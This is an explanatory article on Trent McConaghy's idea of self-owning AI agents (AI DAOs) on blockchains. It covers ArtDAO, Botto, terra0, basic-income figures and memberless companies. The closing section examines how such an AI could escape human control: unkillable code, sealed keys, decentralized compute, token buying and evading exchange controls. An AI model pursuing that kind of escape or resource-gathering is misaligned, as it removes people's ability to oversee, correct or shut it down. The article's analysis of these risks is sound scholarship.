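# Trent McConaghy's "Nature 2.0": AI Agents That Own Themselves on Blockchains

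## McConaghy's essays and the idea of an AI DAO

Trent McConaghy is a Canadian AI engineer who has argued since 2016 that a computer program could own itself. He calls such a program an AI DAO. It would run on a blockchain, a record that many computers share and no single party can alter or switch off, and it would hold money there under its own rules. It would sell something, pay its bills and keep the profit. No person or company would own it, and perhaps nobody could turn it off. McConaghy argued that people could build one with technology that already existed.

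McConaghy describes a good and a bad outcome of the same engineering. In "Nature 2.0", an essay of June 2018, self-owning machines and forests look after themselves and provide for people. The essay also acknowledges a darker possibility, in which people accidentally give all their control to the bots. P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0*, a wiki page that reprints part of the essay, includes his remark that AI DAOs are "a double-edged sword".

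### From chip design to blockchains

McConaghy grew up on a pig farm in Canada and did AI research for the country's defence department in 1997 and 1998, while still an undergraduate. His first two companies, Analog Design Automation and Solido Design Automation, used AI to help engineers design computer chips. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, bought the first in 2004, and Siemens bought the second in 2017. Between 2004 and 2008 he earned a doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he worked on getting machines to invent new circuits while still using what engineers already knew.

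McConaghy turned to blockchains around 2013. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, a friendly interview (Rutt had invested in his first company and chaired its board), he explained that he looks for technologies with a lot of leverage over society, and that after AI, blockchains seemed to be the next one. That year he and his colleagues began ascribe, which recorded the ownership of digital art on the Bitcoin blockchain. In 2015 came BigchainDB, a database with some of a blockchain's properties, and in 2017 Ocean Protocol, a system for sharing and selling data that is meant to reduce the control companies like Google and Facebook have over the data AI learns from. He still works at Ocean Protocol, now mainly on brain-computer interfaces. Foresight Institute's profile page, *Trent McConaghy*, gives his long-term goal as making sure that humanity has a role in an increasingly autonomous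 world.

McConaghy's writings on self-owning AI begin in 2016 with a two-part essay, the first part titled "AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There". "Nature 2.0: The Cradle of Civilization Gets an Upgrade" followed on 6 June 2018. In January 2024 he published "bci/acc", which proposes speeding up brain-computer interfaces so that humans can compete with superintelligence. He was already writing about AI as a threat to human existence in 2016, and already proposing a faster link between brains and computers as the answer.

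### Blockchains, keys and contracts

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), a group that promotes basic income, quotes McConaghy's three-part definition of a blockchain in its summary of "Nature 2.0". Under this definition, no single entity owns or controls the record, whatever someone writes into it stays there "unless intentionally changed", and it has assets. The exception for intentional change matters because if enough of the people who run a blockchain adopt new software, they can alter its rules or even its past records, a step known as a hard fork.

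A private key is a secret number that lets its holder spend or move assets recorded on the blockchain. The network checks the number but not the holder's identity, so the holder need not be a person, and much of what follows depends on this.

Bitcoin is McConaghy's favourite example of what such a system can get people to do. He explained on The Jim Rutt Show that people around the world run machines that secure the network, and about every ten minutes one of them wins some new bitcoins. The chance of winning rises with the computing work a machine contributes. The prize was 12.5 bitcoins when he gave the example and has since fallen to 3.125, because the rules halve it roughly every four years. No one hires or supervises the people who run the machines. McConaghy, who has a background in optimization, sees Bitcoin as an optimizer that pays people to maximize the total computing work protecting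 it. He then asked what other goals a person could write into such a system.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and send assets by its own rules. McConaghy contrasts smart contracts, which run on machines owned by many different people, with an ordinary website like Amazon's, which runs on the company's own servers, so its boss can shut it down. Smart contracts are commonly used for lending without a bank. The contract takes a borrower's collateral, pays out the loan and passes interest to the lender.

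A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is code on a blockchain that owns assets and acts by rules, with or without human votes. McConaghy, quoted by BIEN, describes it as "autonomous code that can own stuff". The best-known early example was The DAO, a 2016 investment fund. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), it raised about $160 million and then lost more than $50 million through a bug.

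People disagree about what counts as a DAO. McConaghy includes Bitcoin, and even considers it a form of life, an idea he credits to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The reference article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* notes that others have also called Bitcoin the first DAO, but finds that the term now means an organization built from smart contracts on top of an existing blockchain. The definition matters because Bitcoin is very hard to stop, which makes McConaghy's case look strong. But Bitcoin does one simple thing, and thousands of people have a financial reason to keep it going. A new contract that sells pictures could run on a blockchain that is just as hard to stop, yet nobody might care whether the contract kept earning money.

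A DAO and an AI program control money in different ways. McConaghy told The Jim Rutt Show that a DAO on Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, has its own wallet and, in effect, its own private keys. An Ethereum contract has an address and a balance but no actual private key, and its published code alone determines when money leaves. An AI program on an ordinary computer needs a real key to spend money. That key has to be stored on some machine, and the machine's owner may be able to copy it.

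### Adding the AI

In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described a DAO as an entity that lives on the internet and runs by itself but hires people for the jobs it cannot do. The venture capital firm Variant quotes this definition and sums it up as "Automation at the center, humans at the edges", but says the wave of DAOs between 2020 and 2022 did not fit it. The automation Buterin had in mind was also fairly unintelligent. A contract can follow a rule such as "release the money if more than half vote yes", but it cannot judge whether a project deserves the money.

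McConaghy proposed filling that gap with AI. In his view, an AI could make the subtle decisions that a DAO cannot, and the DAO could supply the resources that an AI lacks. He called the combination an AI DAO and defined it as either a DAO whose decisions an AI makes or an AI that runs on decentralized computers. He described it in terms of control engineering, as a system that repeatedly takes in information, updates its internal state and acts on the world, earning enough to keep running.

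McConaghy's 2016 essay gives three features that set an AI DAO apart from ordinary AI. It has access to resources, it can amass more of them, and humans may be unable to control it. These claims are not equally secure. Smart contracts can hold assets, and already could in 2016. Whether the code can amass more depends on somebody wanting what it sells. Whether humans can control it depends largely on a condition that McConaghy puts in brackets in *bci/acc*, a set of slides from about 2024. He writes there that every contract is sovereign "if no governance", meaning that it can keep running and acting without anyone's permission. But plenty of contracts do have governance, because some people have the power to change the code.

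He sketched three designs, which differ in where the intelligence sits.

One design puts AI at the edges. The smart contract in the middle stays simple, and AI agents take roles that people would otherwise fill, such as voting. This is the most modest design and the easiest to build. Aragon's *The future of DAOs is powered by AI*, an article from a maker of DAO software, takes up McConaghy's argument that AI token-holders would always vote, so no decision would stall for lack of a quorum. Its own examples are simple. An agent might vote no on any proposal to issue more voting tokens, which would dilute everyone else's power, or vote yes only on proposals that have been through a seven-day waiting period. A person still owns the tokens and can take them back. But if every voter were a bot that owned its tokens, the DAO would have no people left in it, without any change to the contract.

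In another design, the AI is itself the program that holds the money. This comes closest to what most people would picture, but a large neural network requires too much computation to run on a blockchain like Ethereum, where the computers that check the record all repeat each calculation. That repetition is manageable for simple tasks such as adding up votes. McConaghy conceded the problem on The Jim Rutt Show when Rutt pressed him on where a shared AI model for carmakers would run. He said that running it directly on the blockchain was not really feasible at any serious size, and that one alternative was to keep it in one of the carmakers' data centres and give each firm a key with limited powers. That may be a sensible way to share a model, but the model would not own itself. The *bci/acc* slides, from eight years after the first essay, still list large-scale decentralized computing for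 AI as "emerging", even though they put decentralized AI agents under "now".

The remaining design is a swarm. Ants find short routes to food without a map by leaving scent trails and following the stronger ones. In McConaghy's version, many simple agents react to one another through the blockchain, with no master program. In *Web3 notes*, a write-up of an October session on Nature 2.0, Fairhead (2018) places the swarm between two extremes, many AI agents feeding one contract and many contracts sending signals to AI agents, and calls something like it the most likely outcome. The swarm avoids the cost problem because each agent can be small. It is also the vaguest of the designs, because somebody would still have to find simple rules that together produce a competent business.

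### How someone would build one

The "three paths" of the 2016 title are routes to an AI DAO. Someone could start with a DAO and add AI, for example by replacing the human voters of an investment fund one at a time. They could start with an AI, such as a program that makes pictures, and give it a wallet and a contract. Or they could take an online service that people already pay for, turn it into a DAO and then add AI. The third route is attractive because the service has customers before anyone tries to make it independent. By 2018 there was a fourth route, starting with a physical service like Uber, which Fairhead's notes also record. This route leads towards the self-owning cars and forests of "Nature 2.0".

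All of these routes end with the same awkward step, in which the builders give up control. McConaghy had to plan for this step at his own company, and the plan he described on The Jim Rutt Show illustrates what it involves. The part of Ocean that fixed the number of its tokens was already hard to change. For most of the rest, the team could upgrade the code whenever three out of five keyholders agreed, which was useful because young software is full of bugs. The team planned to remove those keys over time. After that, only a hard fork could change the system, which would require persuading a large number of people to switch software.

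A DAO can look independent for years while five people keep the power to rewrite it. They have good reason to keep that power, because The DAO lost its money through a bug, and a team that gives up its keys can't fix the next one. For a DAO to become independent, someone has to decide that its code is finished, and that person usually gives up something valuable by doing so.

### ArtDAO

McConaghy's worked example is a program that makes and sells art. He called it ArtDAO, and the recipe is short:

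1. An art engine generates an image.
2. The program registers the image on a blockchain as its own work.
3. It issues a limited number of editions, each of them a token that one owner at a time can hold.
4. It puts the editions up for sale on an online marketplace.
5. A buyer pays in cryptocurrency. The edition moves to the buyer's wallet and the money moves to the program's.
6. The program keeps the proceeds and goes back to the beginning.

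McConaghy had worked on nearly every part of this example, which makes it more credible than most thought experiments. He had spent a decade on creative machines and had worked on ascribe, which was built to register digital art and issue editions of it. In "Nature 2.0" he repeated the example and said, as quoted by BIEN, "This is possible with today's technology".

For the art engine he suggested two methods. Deep Dream, a technique from Google, alters a picture so that a neural network detects more and more of the patterns it has learned to recognize. Genetic programming would start with a batch of random programs that each draw a picture. It would score the pictures, keep the programs that drew the better ones, mix their parts, add a few random changes and repeat.

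ArtDAO could also use genetic programming to change itself. If the method can breed programs that draw, it can in principle breed the program that runs the business, which decides how many editions to issue, what to charge, and when to try a new style. According to BIEN, in McConaghy's scenario the program evolves its own code this way as its wealth grows, with no human in control.

But code on a blockchain is supposed to stay as its author wrote it, so ArtDAO would need a way to change its own code. It could publish a new contract and send its money there, or it could keep a fixed core that holds the money and looks up the current version of everything else. Programmers routinely do both. A rule would approve ArtDAO's upgrades, whereas people approved each one at Ocean. That rule would need to be good, because a single bad mutation in the part that handles payments could empty the wallet.

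A blockchain can do only part of ArtDAO's work by itself. Smart contracts are well suited to registering the image, issuing the editions and swapping a token for a payment, because these steps are bookkeeping. Generating the image takes computing that is too expensive to do on the blockchain, so ArtDAO would have to rent an outside computer. The image file would normally be stored elsewhere too, with only a digital fingerprint of it on the blockchain. Even restarting the process requires outside help, because an Ethereum contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction. ArtDAO could offer a small reward for sending one, in the same way that Bitcoin pays its miners. ArtDAO could still work, since a program with money can buy services and the sellers don't much care who the customer is, but it would depend on outside providers.

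Step five, selling the pictures, gets one line in the recipe, but it is the only step that brings in money. If nobody buys the pictures, ArtDAO spends its starting funds and stops. Breeding the pictures also depends on buyers, because it needs a score, and the natural score is whether a picture sells. Genetic programming usually needs thousands of scored attempts to find anything good, which would take a very long time at a few sales a month. The recipe therefore really only supports the claim that the program could own wealth, and the claim that it accumulates wealth is much weaker.

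### Botto, an artist with a committee

Botto, an AI artist devised by the German artist Mario Klingemann, is close to ArtDAO. It has been selling work since 2021, and by the end of 2024 it had sold roughly 150 pieces for a total of more than $5 million. McConaghy was right at least that people would pay for pictures from a machine with a blockchain wallet.

Botto follows McConaghy's recipe but adds a weekly vote. The software generates far more images than anyone could look at and picks out a few hundred each week. People who hold Botto's tokens vote on them, and the winner is auctioned. The software also uses the votes to predict what the voters will like next. This deals with the shortage of scores, because Botto gets opinions on hundreds of pictures for every one it sells. But it also means that Botto's taste depends on people voting every week.

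People also run the organization. Fortune (2026) describes Simon Hudson, whose project is Botto, as one of a group who belong to the DAO that manages the artist. Token-holders share the proceeds and vote on how the project develops, so Botto has owners in a fairly ordinary sense, though they are scattered and many use pseudonyms. Fortune notes that anyone may vote in a DAO, but a few large holders often decide the result. Many investors and founders have soured on DAOs. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, complained that after five years of experiments, governance had happened almost everywhere except on the blockchain.

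In principle, Botto's people could let the software's own predictions choose the weekly winner, send all the proceeds to a contract and destroy the keys. But the token-holders would be voting to give up their income and their say, and the software would lose the weekly votes that teach it what people like.

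## Nature 2.0: machines and forests that own themselves

In his June 2018 essay, McConaghy moved on from programs that sell pictures to things people depend on, such as cars, power grids and forests. Nature 2.0 is his name for machines and ecosystems that own themselves, sustain themselves and provide for people. He modeled it on wild nature, which he calls Nature 1.0. Nobody owns a wild forest, and it doesn't run on money. Its plants and animals live off one another without a manager, which McConaghy sees as abundance rather than scarcity. The forest is also "anti-fragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that grow stronger after shocks. According to Fairhead's notes, natural systems also nest inside one another, from tree to forest to planet, and McConaghy hoped self-owning machines would combine in the same way.

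The comparison with nature is fairly loose. Wild nature is full of scarcity, since trees compete for light and most seedlings die. A self-owning machine also constantly needs money for electricity and repairs, while a forest gets its sunlight free. McConaghy's example of an anti-fragile machine is Bitcoin. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that whenever people tried to hack it, other people fixed the bugs. But many of the people who fixed the bugs owned bitcoins, and strangers would need some other reason to care about a self-owning bridge.

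McConaghy thought people could reach Nature 2.0 by starting from either machines or ecosystems. With machines, engineers would build a self-driving car and then make it self-owning, so that it kept its fares and paid for its repairs. Roads, wind farms and power grids would follow. With ecosystems, the law would first give rights to a forest or a river. It would then receive an AI to make its decisions and a blockchain wallet to pay for things, and eventually it would no longer need human stewards.

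Fairhead's notes also include the question "what happens when the roads want to eat the forests?" A road funded by tolls earns more with more lanes, and a neighboring forest that earns a little from timber couldn't outbid it for the land. Self-ownership wouldn't settle the dispute. Somebody would have to write a limit into the road's code, or a government would have to decide where roads may go, as governments do now.

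### Rights for rivers

The idea of giving nature legal rights predates blockchains. The law professor Christopher Stone proposed it in 1972, and the Pennsylvania town of Tamaqua passed the first American ordinance granting such rights in 2006. Ecuador added the rights of nature to its constitution two years later. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) counts six countries, about seven tribal nations and about fifty American municipalities with such laws, though courts have hardly tested whether anyone can enforce them.

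One of McConaghy's own examples, a bill of rights for Lake Erie, failed that test when a federal court struck it down in 2020. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, had passed it the year before. The text that P2P Foundation reprints wrongly credits the state of Ohio, and Agosto Foundation's *Web3 and Ecosystemic Resilience* repeats the error.

New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has been a legal person since 2017, is a better example. Two human guardians represent it, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. McConaghy would eventually give that job to an AI. But sensor data can't determine what the AI should prioritize. Someone would have to choose between clean water, fish and the people on the banks, and whoever chose would be acting as the guardian. Replacing the guardians would also take away a role that Māori fought for over many decades.

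### Plantoid, terra0 and the Sovereign Nature Initiative

Artists made the first attempts at self-owning things. Plantoid, which the legal scholar and artist Primavera De Filippi began in the mid-2010s, is a metal flower with a cryptocurrency wallet. When a visitor sends it money, it lights up and moves. Once it has collected enough, artists propose designs for a new Plantoid, the donors vote, and a smart contract pays the winner to build it. The software can collect the money, count the votes and release the payment without anyone's help. Plantoids can reproduce this way, but they depend on donations from people who like the idea. People also have to design and weld the sculptures, vote, and provide space and electricity. De Filippi and other artists had made roughly a dozen Plantoids by the early 2020s, and some recent ones use AI to talk to visitors.

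terra0 was more ambitious. Its founders, a group of artists and programmers in Berlin, proposed in 2016 that a forest could sell its own timber. A smart contract would use satellite or drone images to work out how many trees could safely go, and would then sell licences to cut them. With the income, the forest would gradually pay back the people who had bought the land, and end up owning itself. After that it could buy more land.

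No forest owns itself, but terra0 has built smaller projects. In 2018 it sold tokens that each stood for a living dahlia, and it gave a potted tree in a gallery a contract that could hold visitors' donations and use them to pay for the tree's care, though a person did the watering. Hampshire, one of terra0's founders, argued in *Bot Club Legal Bots* that a DAO could defend its property as well as any person by paying a human to represent it in court. That works for tokens, which are hard to take without the key, but not for land, because land has to be registered to a person or a company, and a smart contract is neither.

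By 2022 terra0 had turned to this legal problem. For that year's Carnegie International, an exhibition in Pittsburgh, it made a work about a black gum tree and an organization that would act for it. The reading list from Carnegie Museum of Art (2023) includes articles on DAOs and a radio piece on how companies became people. terra0 also sold tokens tied to a forest that Tesla was expected to clear for a factory. The Elysian's *A self governing forest by terra0* asked why anyone would invest in a forest that was about to disappear, and doubted that buyers could resell the tokens. A later passage from the essay, quoted in a reader's comment on The Elysian, settles for a forest that is "collectively governed" rather than self-governing. This is a much more modest idea, similar to what conservation trusts already do.

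The Sovereign Nature Initiative, launched in Berlin in June 2019, aimed to fund research, prototypes and art that would help bring about Nature 2.0. According to *Sovereign Nature*, an account by its branding studio, Certain Everything, the initiative was a DAO with no central governing body, in which any member could propose a project and all could vote. People therefore made the decisions, and the software counted their votes. The initiative later worked on digital collectibles linked to real wildlife, which raise money for conservation groups. The human staff of those groups spend the money on the animals, which don't hold any of it themselves.

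### Could self-owning cars pay for a basic income?

McConaghy's most concrete promise for people is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. He credits JP Doomernik with the idea of funding it through self-owning machines. A self-owning car would carry passengers for money, as an Uber driver does. Its costs would be "just gas and maintenance", because it would have no driver or shareholders to pay. It would send its profit to a blockchain that divided the money equally among everyone who could show they were human. Self-owning trucks, roads and power grids would distribute their profits the same way.

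McConaghy gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each car drives 50,000 miles a year and makes 20 cents a mile after all costs, including money set aside for its replacement. Its yearly profit is then $10,000. If the basic income is $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, each person's income requires the profit from 1.2 cars.

At that rate, the United States, with about 260 million adults, would need some 310 million cars, which would drive nearly five times as far as all American vehicles do now. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 64 million heavily used cars could cover that distance, or about one car for every four adults. The last column of the table shows the income if self-owning vehicles drove all those miles.

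| Profit per mile | Yearly profit per car | Cars per adult needed for $1,000 a month | Monthly income per adult if they drove every US mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $5,000 | 2.4 | about $100 |
| 20 cents | $10,000 | 1.2 | about $205 |
| 50 cents | $25,000 | 0.48 | about $510 |
| $1 | $50,000 | 0.24 | about $1,030 |

Paying $1,000 a month would take about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly what all American corporations together now earn after tax. To cover that alone, the cars would have to take over all driving in the country and clear about a dollar on every mile. McConaghy would reply that cars are only the beginning, but self-owning machines would still need to be a very large part of the economy before anyone could live on the proceeds.

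Someone also has to buy the first car. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) thought some people would set up an ownerless business for the technical challenge, and that future customers might help fund it because they expected lower prices. This is plausible for a small online service but harder to believe for 64 million cars, which would cost $3.2 trillion at $50,000 each. Fairhead's notes suggest selling tokens to buy a farm and then handing its management to an AI, and the same could work for cars. But most people who buy such tokens want a return, which would reduce what the cars could pay into the basic income.

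The lower prices that Bayern mentions are also a problem for McConaghy's scheme. Bayern's example is a network of vending machines that could charge less because it doesn't need to make a profit. A self-owning taxi could do the same, and would have to if rival fleets cut their fares. Lower fares would benefit passengers but not people who never take taxis, and they would leave less money for the basic income.

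Competition wouldn't necessarily eliminate all of the profit. As long as company-owned taxis set the price, fares have to be high enough to give shareholders a normal return, and a car without shareholders could pass that return on to the public. An 8 percent return on a $50,000 car is $4,000 a year. With 64 million cars, each adult would get about $80 a month, a welcome dividend but too small to be a basic income.

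Whoever writes the car's code also chooses the rule that sends its profits to people. If that person can still change the code, they can redirect the money, but if nobody can change it, nobody can fix the rule when people start to cheat. People would register fake humans, because each registered human would receive $12,000 a year. McConaghy accepts that proof of being human may be imperfect but still calls the distribution side "straightforward", though it is probably the hardest part. A government could raise the same money by taxing company-owned taxis, and it already has lists of its citizens. Self-ownership removes the need for a parliament to agree, as long as the cars keep giving the money away and aren't crowded out by cars that keep it.

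In *A Response to Nature 2.0*, Michael Shea (2018) asked an online forum to comment on an article about McConaghy's October 2018 talk on Nature 2.0. In reply, Josh Fairhead wondered how people would find purpose once a basic income had removed the need to work, and how the builders would avoid repeating the internet builders' mistake of overlooking security. The worry about purpose applies to any basic income. Security matters more here, because a thief who found one bug in the cars' shared code could take everyone's income at once.

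### Companies without members

A program that sells pictures for cryptocurrency can operate without any legal status, but a car needs registration and insurance, and a forest needs a title deed. BIEN reports McConaghy's claim that AI DAOs can get rights "using today's law".

Bayern had already worked out how to do this with an LLC, or limited liability company, a common American business form whose owners are its members. An LLC can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Many states have adopted a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. But the statute also lists the rules that a company's founders may not change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list, so Bayern argued that the founders can waive it.

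Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the machine and the rights to its software to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

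This leaves a company that has no members and is run by software. The company is a legal person, but the AI is not and has no rights. The distinction hardly matters for most purposes, because the AI can control the car through the company that owns it.

Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, objected that courts would never let a company carry on after its only member had left, because lawmakers clearly never meant to allow it. Bayern replied that founders could get the same result without an empty company. They could set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Or, as he suggested on Oxford Law Blogs, they could have thousands of members and require a unanimous vote to change the agreement, so that in practice it would never change. A judge who wanted to ban the empty company would have to explain why these arrangements are acceptable. Bayern's argument seems stronger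 in practice, though it rests on reading statutes rather than on any court's approval of such a company.

However, the company must pay its fees and answer lawsuits. If it doesn't, the state can dissolve it, and it will lose the lawsuits by default. The designer may still be liable for building something dangerous. An AI DAO that becomes a company can own a forest, but it also gives a government an address where it can contact the DAO and a legal way to shut it down, which makes the DAO less sovereign than McConaghy hoped.

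Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agreed with Bayern about the law but was appalled by what would follow from it. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, told readers of the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, that scholars broadly agreed that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in charge of a corporation. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest. That makes sense, since nobody can send an algorithm to prison. A company would also give the algorithm a name to trade under, and its customers need never learn that no human was behind it.

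LoPucki added that most countries' company forms allow this, that a company can move to a friendlier jurisdiction, and that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. The United States passed a law in 2021 to find out, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. The argument about crime is less convincing as a case against Bayern's method, because criminals already hide behind shell companies with a paid human's name on the form, and criminal software could do the same.

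Peter Salib, also a law professor, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he argues that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue would make them less likely to attack humanity, because an AI that can trade with people has something to lose by fighting them. The argument depends on the AI expecting to gain more from trade than from taking what it wants, which becomes less likely as the AI gets stronger.

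### What legislatures have done

*Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a June 2025 survey of the law, lists Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah as US states where smart contracts can run a registered company. But Wyoming's original 2021 law let software manage a company only if someone could still update its smart contracts, and people would have to give up that power for the software to own itself. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes students working on an arrangement in which an AI manages a DAO company for its human members, who can presumably remove it.

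Other laws rule out personhood for AI altogether. Idaho passed the first in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Both laws also bar personhood for nature, so they block McConaghy's route through ecosystems as well as any direct route for machines. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, warned fellow legislators about robot brothels, orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. In comments for *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, she said Idaho wanted to protect human rights and individual accountability.

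These bans may not stop Bayern's method, because it requires only that corporations be legal persons, and they still are in both states. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey arguing that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates. Utah denies personhood to an AI but will register an organization that runs on code.

A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's manager or officer. John Ehrett, a critic of AI personhood, nevertheless expects American politics to recognize some form of it eventually (*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, 2026). Bayern's method doesn't require that recognition, and a ban in Ohio alone would do little to stop it. American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it, so a founder who wanted a company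 without members would need only one state willing to allow it.

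## Whether a self-owning AI could escape human control

"Nature 2.0" spends only a few lines on how self-owning machines could go wrong. In the passage that P2P Foundation reprints, McConaghy describes a future in which "we inadvertently give all our control to the bots", and adds the hashtag "#ooops". In this scenario, people hand over control because it's convenient. By 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he was mainly worried about a superintelligence that would take control whether or not anyone offered it.

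People could give control away to quite simple programs. In *AI DAOs*, a page of excerpts from his 2016 essays, McConaghy suggests that investors in The DAO let software cast their votes. The software could start by voting yes to everything. Later versions could vote at random, then use a simple formula, and eventually a neural network. Investors could take their votes back at any point, but people rarely take back a chore they have handed off. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) lists low participation among the main problems of DAOs, so a modest number of bots could decide most questions.

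Self-owning infrastructure would be harder to take back. Suppose a self-owning power grid had supplied a city for twenty years. The city might still be technically able to shut the grid down, but it would be very reluctant to do so if that meant a blackout.

McConaghy's fear requires a single program that is unstoppable, harmful and powerful, and a program can have one of these properties without the others. Tornado Cash, a set of Ethereum contracts that hides where money came from, kept running after the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 and prosecutors pursued its developers, because the developers had given up the power to change the core contracts. Criminals used it, but the contracts had no aims and could only follow their fixed rules. A program with harmful aims may be easy to stop if it runs on one laptop. The software that runs a stock exchange has a great deal of power, but its operators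 can turn it off.

His essays, slides and interviews together give roughly this argument for how such a program could arise:

1. No single party can switch off code on an open blockchain.
2. Such code can hold money and make more of it.
3. An AI can direct the code and change itself.
4. A superintelligence would spread itself across such systems, so it would be too late to unplug it.
5. Nothing guarantees that it would respect humans.

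### How people reversed The DAO's losses

McConaghy's usual example of unstoppable code is Bitcoin, which runs on tens of thousands of machines. He told Rutt that some people would keep it running even after a nuclear war. But even when no single party can stop a system, people may still be able to change it if enough of them agree, as happened with Ethereum in 2016.

The DAO finished raising money in May of that year. Its contract had a bug that made it pay out withdrawals before updating the record of what each person had left. On 17 June an attacker used this to withdraw the same money over and over, taking about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth more than $50 million. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for about a month, which gave people time to debate how to respond. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum adopted a hard fork that moved the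 ether to a new contract, where investors could collect refunds. A minority thought nobody should ever rewrite the record and kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

The DAO's code ran as written, but people overruled it by forking the blockchain, and they could do the same to an AI DAO. McConaghy replies that forks are painful. He told The Jim Rutt Show in 2019 that a community can manage one only perhaps every three or six months.

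Even that may be optimistic for forks that take money back. In 2016 Ethereum was only a year old, and The DAO held about 14 percent of all ether, so a large share of the community wanted a refund. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that hundreds of wallets relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether (about $150 million). Ethereum's users never agreed on a fork to release it. People would probably organize a fork against an AI that caused a disaster, but not against one that was merely a nuisance.

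### Who can change the code

A fork is often unnecessary because a few people hold special powers over the contract. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) cites a case from November 2025 in which a thief stole tokens of StakeWise, a DAO, through a flaw in another service. StakeWise's seven-member emergency group destroyed the stolen tokens and issued new ones to the DAO, recovering $20.7 million without having to persuade the rest of Ethereum.

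Such powers are common. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counted 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BSC, another large blockchain, and found that about 10 percent had ever been upgraded. The other 90 percent aren't necessarily independent, since people may still be able to upgrade them. Contracts also share parts. On Ethereum, 65,196 upgraded contracts had only 7,123 separate upgrade histories, so an average change reached about nine contracts. This sharing makes it easier for people to step in, but also easier for one bad upgrade to do a lot of damage.

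DAOs that vote on their upgrades tend to be less democratic than they sound. According to *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025), a project typically starts under a "benevolent dictator" or a small council and distributes power later. Balietti and colleagues warn that even then, a few people may end up in control because they hold so many of the tokens. This concentration of power is bad for democracy, but it means that someone can still stop the AI.

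*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) studied 48 DAOs on Ethereum in which anybody can get voting tokens by buying them or by working for the DAO. An AI with money could do either. Concentrated voting power therefore keeps a DAO under human control only as long as the people who hold the tokens don't sell them.

### Computers, electricity and exchanges

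Even if no one can control a smart contract, the AI that directs it may run on an ordinary server, because large models can hardly run on a blockchain, as McConaghy conceded in 2019. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes intelligence autonomy, which is roughly the ability to work out what to do without instructions, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running without interference. Today's AI agents have plenty of intelligence autonomy, but whoever runs their servers can shut them down. A smart contract may have execution autonomy but no intelligence. According to the survey, giving an agent a wallet provides neither kind of autonomy.

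McConaghy's answer is decentralized computing, in which an AI would run on machines owned by many different people. He hoped in 2024 that such networks would train large language models owned by everyone who took part. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a mid-sized model on computers spread across three continents, though the company organized the work and the computers' owners could have withdrawn. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so this obstacle is shrinking.

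Another obstacle is that a server's owner may be able to copy the agent's private key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes chips with a sealed area where an agent can generate a key that nobody can extract, not even the person who deployed the agent. But a sealed key doesn't prevent the operator from turning off the machine. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which proposes a lasting identity for blockchain agents, acknowledges that when an agent's keys sit on one machine, the operator can still halt or seize it. If the operator unplugs the machine, nobody may be able to spend the agent's money.

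An agent also needs to be able to spend its money. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) are pessimistic about stopping agents on a blockchain, because nobody can normally freeze an account there or reverse a payment. But they note that governments can regulate the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar, can also freeze them. Marino and Juels think these controls can be evaded, and the amount of money that criminals launder through cryptocurrency suggests they're right. Still, even imperfect controls can badly hurt a business that has to pay for its servers every month.

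An essay on the blog of the crypto exchange BitMEX goes further than McConaghy, claiming that the state can't control AIs because it can't kill or meaningfully punish them. This seems wrong, since governments control many things they can't punish, such as aircraft and dams, by dealing with the people who own and run them.

### The first AI billionaire

In 2016 McConaghy predicted that an AI DAO would amass "tremendous wealth" and do what it wanted. He wrote, "The first AI billionaire is coming." The best-known candidate so far is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, put on Twitter in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October a stranger created a joke token called GOAT, the bot promoted it, and by November GOAT's total market value was more than $1 billion.

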